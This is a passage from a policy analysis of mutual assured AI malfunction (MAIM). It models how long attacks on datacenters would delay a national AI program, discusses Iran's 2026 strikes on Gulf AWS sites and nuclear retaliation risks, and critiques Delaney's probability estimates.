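The small effect of destroying existing hardware follows mostly from how fast new hardware arrives. Suppose a country's computing power multiplies by *g* every year, a single attack destroys a share *f* of it, and later deliveries arrive on schedule. After *t* years, the country trails its old path by

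−ln(1 − *f* / *g*ᵗ) / ln *g* years.

The table applies this formula to an attack that destroys 90 percent.

| Growth in computing power each year | Lag just after the attack | One year later | Two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 5.7 years | 2.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 2 times | 3.3 years | 10 months | 4 months |
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 4 months | 1 month |

When hardware triples every year, even a devastating attack has little effect after two years. The immediate lag in the bottom row is roughly consistent with Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, which estimates that a tenfold advantage in computing power is worth one to two years. The formula understates the lasting damage, though, because it counts only hardware and not the research lost during the months when chips were scarce.

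Deliveries might not arrive on schedule after an attack, although the simulation assumes that the country pays whatever it takes to keep to its original plan. Private investors and insurers might refuse to pay for datacenters that an enemy is bombing, and the government would then have to decide whether to replace their money. The policy analyst Anton Leicht told 80,000 Hours that 18 to 24 months is a realistic benchmark for building a large datacenter. Sites already under construction could open sooner, but replacements for the destroyed ones would come too late to help much in the first year. If growth fell from tripling to 1.5 times a year, the lag after one year would rise from four months to more than two years.

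The three-year limit has a different cause. The simulation assumes that close to superintelligence, AI systems improve AI algorithms so quickly that the country soon needs far fewer chips. An attack in the last year would gain more time if this feedback is weaker than assumed, or if finding better algorithms requires large experiments that only big clusters can run. It would gain less time if a few surviving chips are enough to keep the feedback going.

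The simulation also takes the share of hardware destroyed as an input and does not estimate whether an attacker could destroy that much. It leaves out the deaths of researchers and any change in political will. As with the estimates for Iran, the result depends on how hard the country tries to recover, and the range of one to five years assumes maximum effort.

### The Gulf datacenters

On 1 March 2026, the day after the second war with Iran began, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) datacenters in the United Arab Emirates. Another strike landed near a third AWS datacenter, in Bahrain, and damaged it. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* calls this the first physical attack on public cloud infrastructure. Chan (2026), in *Iran's revenge*, quotes Amazon's report of structural damage, disrupted power and, in some cases, water damage from firefighting.

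The attack confirmed part of what Hendrycks and his co-authors had claimed, that datacenters are hard to protect. Mike Chapple, an information technology professor whom Chan quotes, said they are massive and hard to hide. Their guards and fences can keep out intruders but not drones. Iran damaged three datacenters even while the United States and Israel were bombing it.

Banking, payment and consumer services in the region went down, but Chan describes the disruption as localized and limited. AWS groups its datacenters into 39 regions, each with at least three separate zones. When one datacenter fails, others in its zone can take over, but Chapple warned that losing several in the same zone could leave too little capacity. AWS advised customers in the Middle East to move their work to other regions.

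An outage of this kind is weak evidence about whether attacks could stop an AI program. Even an hour without its payment system hurts a bank. A developer whose training run stops can restart it later from the last saved copy of the weights, so the lasting harm depends on how long it takes to find enough other chips. That could take a while, because a training run needs far more chips than a bank does, all closely linked, and there may be no other site with enough free. An AI project could therefore suffer more than a bank from losing one very large datacenter. But losing one datacenter would not end a national AI program, and the simulation suggests that delaying such a program by several years would require destroying at least several dozen sites.

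Iran also did not need to know what the buildings contained. RUSI thinks it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether Israel or the United States ran military work there. The attack could still frighten investors away from the Gulf states, use up their air defenses and disrupt daily life. A government trying to stop a rival's most dangerous AI project would need to know which datacenters the project used, and might have to find out again if it moved.

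Iran may have made a more specific threat later. According to the newsletter Memorandum, Iran's Revolutionary Guards named 18 American and other technology companies as legitimate targets on 1 April, and two days later an Iranian spokesman threatened the Stargate AI campus in Abu Dhabi. If the report is right, Iran threatened a major AI site, but apparently because its enemies valued the site and not to enforce a limit on AI research, which makes it a threat of punishment in the terms used for nuclear threats.

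### Retaliation between nuclear powers

Iran attacked an American company's datacenters even though the United States has nuclear weapons. But Iran was already at war, and the datacenters were outside the United States. A Chinese attack on datacenters in the United States, or an American attack on datacenters in China, would start a war between two nuclear powers by striking the territory of one of them.

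Israel and the United States did not face that risk in June 2025, because Iran had no nuclear weapons. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for how much a nuclear arsenal changes the calculation. It asks how large the gain must be to justify a first strike meant to disarm a nuclear rival. If the strike costs *I*, succeeds with probability π, and brings retaliation costing *D* when it fails, the gain must exceed

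(*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / π.

If *I* is 1 and *D* is 100, an attacker who is 90 percent sure of success needs a gain of about 12. The required gain rises to 102 at 50 percent and 910 at 10 percent. The paper contrasts this with a race to AGI, where it predicts the winner will dominate so completely that the loser cannot retaliate.

Attacking a datacenter is different because it can succeed without hitting the rival's missiles. The attacker must then weigh its gain against *I* + *qD*, where *q* is the chance of nuclear retaliation. With the same figures, the total is 3 if *q* is 2 percent and 21 if *q* is 20 percent. The argument about credibility is largely about *q*. The attacker's own nuclear weapons give the victim a strong reason to limit its response, which lowers *q*. But *q* would rise with the size of the attack, and in the simulation, small attacks achieved little.

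*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a RAND paper by Michael Mazarr, argues that the threat is not credible because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. The simulation's estimate is lower, at several dozen targets, but it is meant to be conservative, and some sites might need several attacks. The simulation rates an American attack as very difficult and a Chinese one as almost impossible, because China would have more to destroy and fewer means of reaching it, and damage to the chip supply would hurt its own AI program too.

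Mazarr adds that the nuclear peace of the Cold War came from each side's ability to retaliate, which made a first strike pointless, while MAIM would make first strikes routine. He proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programs, and that the United States disperse, hide and harden its own. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid hardening that others could see as a drastic escalation, because MAIM requires each side's AI projects to stay vulnerable. The two proposals are hard to combine. Successful hardening would make the threat to disrupt AI ineffective, and hardening that has only begun gives a rival a reason to attack before it is finished, as Iran's tunnels did for Israel.

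The United States has not said clearly how it would respond to such an attack. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls this a significant gap and recommends credible commitments to specific responses, such as sanctions and diplomatic consequences. Most of the detailed plan would stay secret, with a deliberately less specific version made public. Sanctions would do little to stop a government that thought its survival was at stake. A promise of severe military retaliation might, but it would also weaken the mutual threat that MAIM relies on.

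### Delaney's 25 percent

In December 2025, Oscar Delaney of IAPS reduced the case for MAIM to three claims and gave each a probability. Each probability is conditional on the claims before it being true. For simplicity, he assumed that the United States leads in AI and China is the attacker.

| Claim | Probability | A reason for it | A reason against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| China expects near-total loss of power if only the United States gets superintelligence | 70 percent | A small lead could grow quickly once AI automates research | Even a superintelligence may be unable to disable every Chinese nuclear weapon |
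| China acts, and delays American AI by at least six months | 60 percent | China will not trust American promises to respect its sovereignty | Fear of retaliation and escalation |
| The United States backs down and does not risk a world war | 60 percent | Avoiding nuclear war matters more to the American public than dominance | Hawks may prevail, or the United States may think China is bluffing |

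Multiplying the three estimates gives 25 percent. These estimates are one analyst's judgments. Lowering each by 10 percentage points would reduce the result to 15 percent, and raising each by 10 would increase it to 39 percent.

The meaning of the 25 percent is also unclear. Delaney describes it as the chance that these dynamics slow AI by at least six months, but he defines the second claim to include a six-month delay, so the first two claims alone give a 42 percent chance of one. The full product is better read as the chance that China attacks effectively and the United States then gives way. It also leaves out the outcome that deterrence is meant to produce, in which the United States holds back because it expects an attack and China never has to launch one. Delaney recognizes this possibility but does not give it a separate probability.

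The third claim depends heavily on what China does with its own AI program. Delaney thinks the United States would probably escalate if China attacked American projects while racing ahead with its own. If China also slowed down, the United States could accept a joint limit more easily. It would still face an assurance problem like Iran's, because it would have to believe that stopping would leave it safe, based on evidence from a government that had just attacked it.

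Delaney rates the chance of the United States backing down at 60 percent, partly because he expects that a determined China could do real damage without nuclear weapons. In the simulation, on which he advised, a Chinese military attack looks much less likely to do such damage, but the simulation does not cover cyberattacks. If the simulation is right, his estimate depends mostly on China being able to keep up covert sabotage for months. Iran lost at most a few months of output to Stuxnet, and AI companies will probably improve their security as the danger becomes clearer.

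### Who would attack

Burdette and Demelash apply their framework for preventive war over AGI to three scenarios of how the pressure to attack might build. They judge the probability of war to be low, but find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one.

This second finding fits poorly with MAIM, in which the trailing state sabotages the leader. A state that already had AGI would probably have more military power than its rival and less reason to fear retaliation. It would also have seen what AGI can do, whereas a state trying to prevent a monopoly would have to act on a forecast.

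The nuclear precedents fit the finding fairly well. When Bertrand Russell proposed preventive strikes on the Soviet Union, only the United States had the bomb. The United States considered attacking China's program when China had no bomb, and Israel, which is widely believed to have nuclear weapons, bombed Iraq, Syria and Iran, which had none. In each case, the side ahead in nuclear weapons was trying to keep the other from catching up. None of these cases involved a weaker state attacking a nuclear power to stop it from moving further ahead, which is what China would be doing in Delaney's example.

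Clark warns that people who advise governments on AI could make leaders more willing to attack by telling them how powerful it may become, even though this seems plainly better than leaving them uninformed. Delaney's first claim implies a similar risk, since making China more concerned about American AI raises the chance that MAIM takes hold, and with it the chance of war.

### What a delay could achieve

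Rehman and his RAND colleagues, quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, object that a threat to wreck an AI program may not deter anyone. A state ends up without its program whether it gives in or defies the threat and is attacked, so it may as well try. In the earlier illustration of Iran's choices, this means setting *L*, the loss from being disrupted, to zero, so the chance of disruption has to reach 100 percent before holding back is as good as advancing. Money wasted on destroyed datacenters makes *L* larger than zero, but *L* will still seem small if the prize is dominance over every rival.

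The problem is worse if an attack only delays the program. A state may prefer reaching superintelligence three years late to never reaching it, even if an attack is certain. The threat deters such a state only if it expects a rival to get there first during the delay or fears further punishment. An attacker that used the delay to take the lead would become the obvious next target.

Hendrycks and Khoja would settle for MAIM delaying the most destabilizing projects "for some years," until states can agree on limits they can verify. If a rival responded to early sabotage by hardening its datacenters and refusing to negotiate, other states would have clear evidence of its intentions before they considered escalating. They also argue that the threat can work even if nobody can tell who carried out the sabotage, because a developer only has to expect that someone will sabotage its project.

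A delay of one to five years would fit this aim reasonably well if the two sides used it to negotiate. That looks unlikely in the simulation, where an attack would push the surviving AI work into hardened sites under military control and make the victim treat the attacker as an immediate threat. Iran also became more secretive after the 2025 strikes.

Less severe sabotage might cause less hostility, and the simulation does not settle whether cyberattacks or economic sanctions could deter on their own. *Against racing to AGI* argues that cyberattacks would probably not remain an option for long. Security at AI projects is likely to rise, partly through better surveillance using AI, until covert sabotage may no longer work. Deterrence would then depend entirely on the threat of missile attacks, a situation the paper describes as dangerously unstable.
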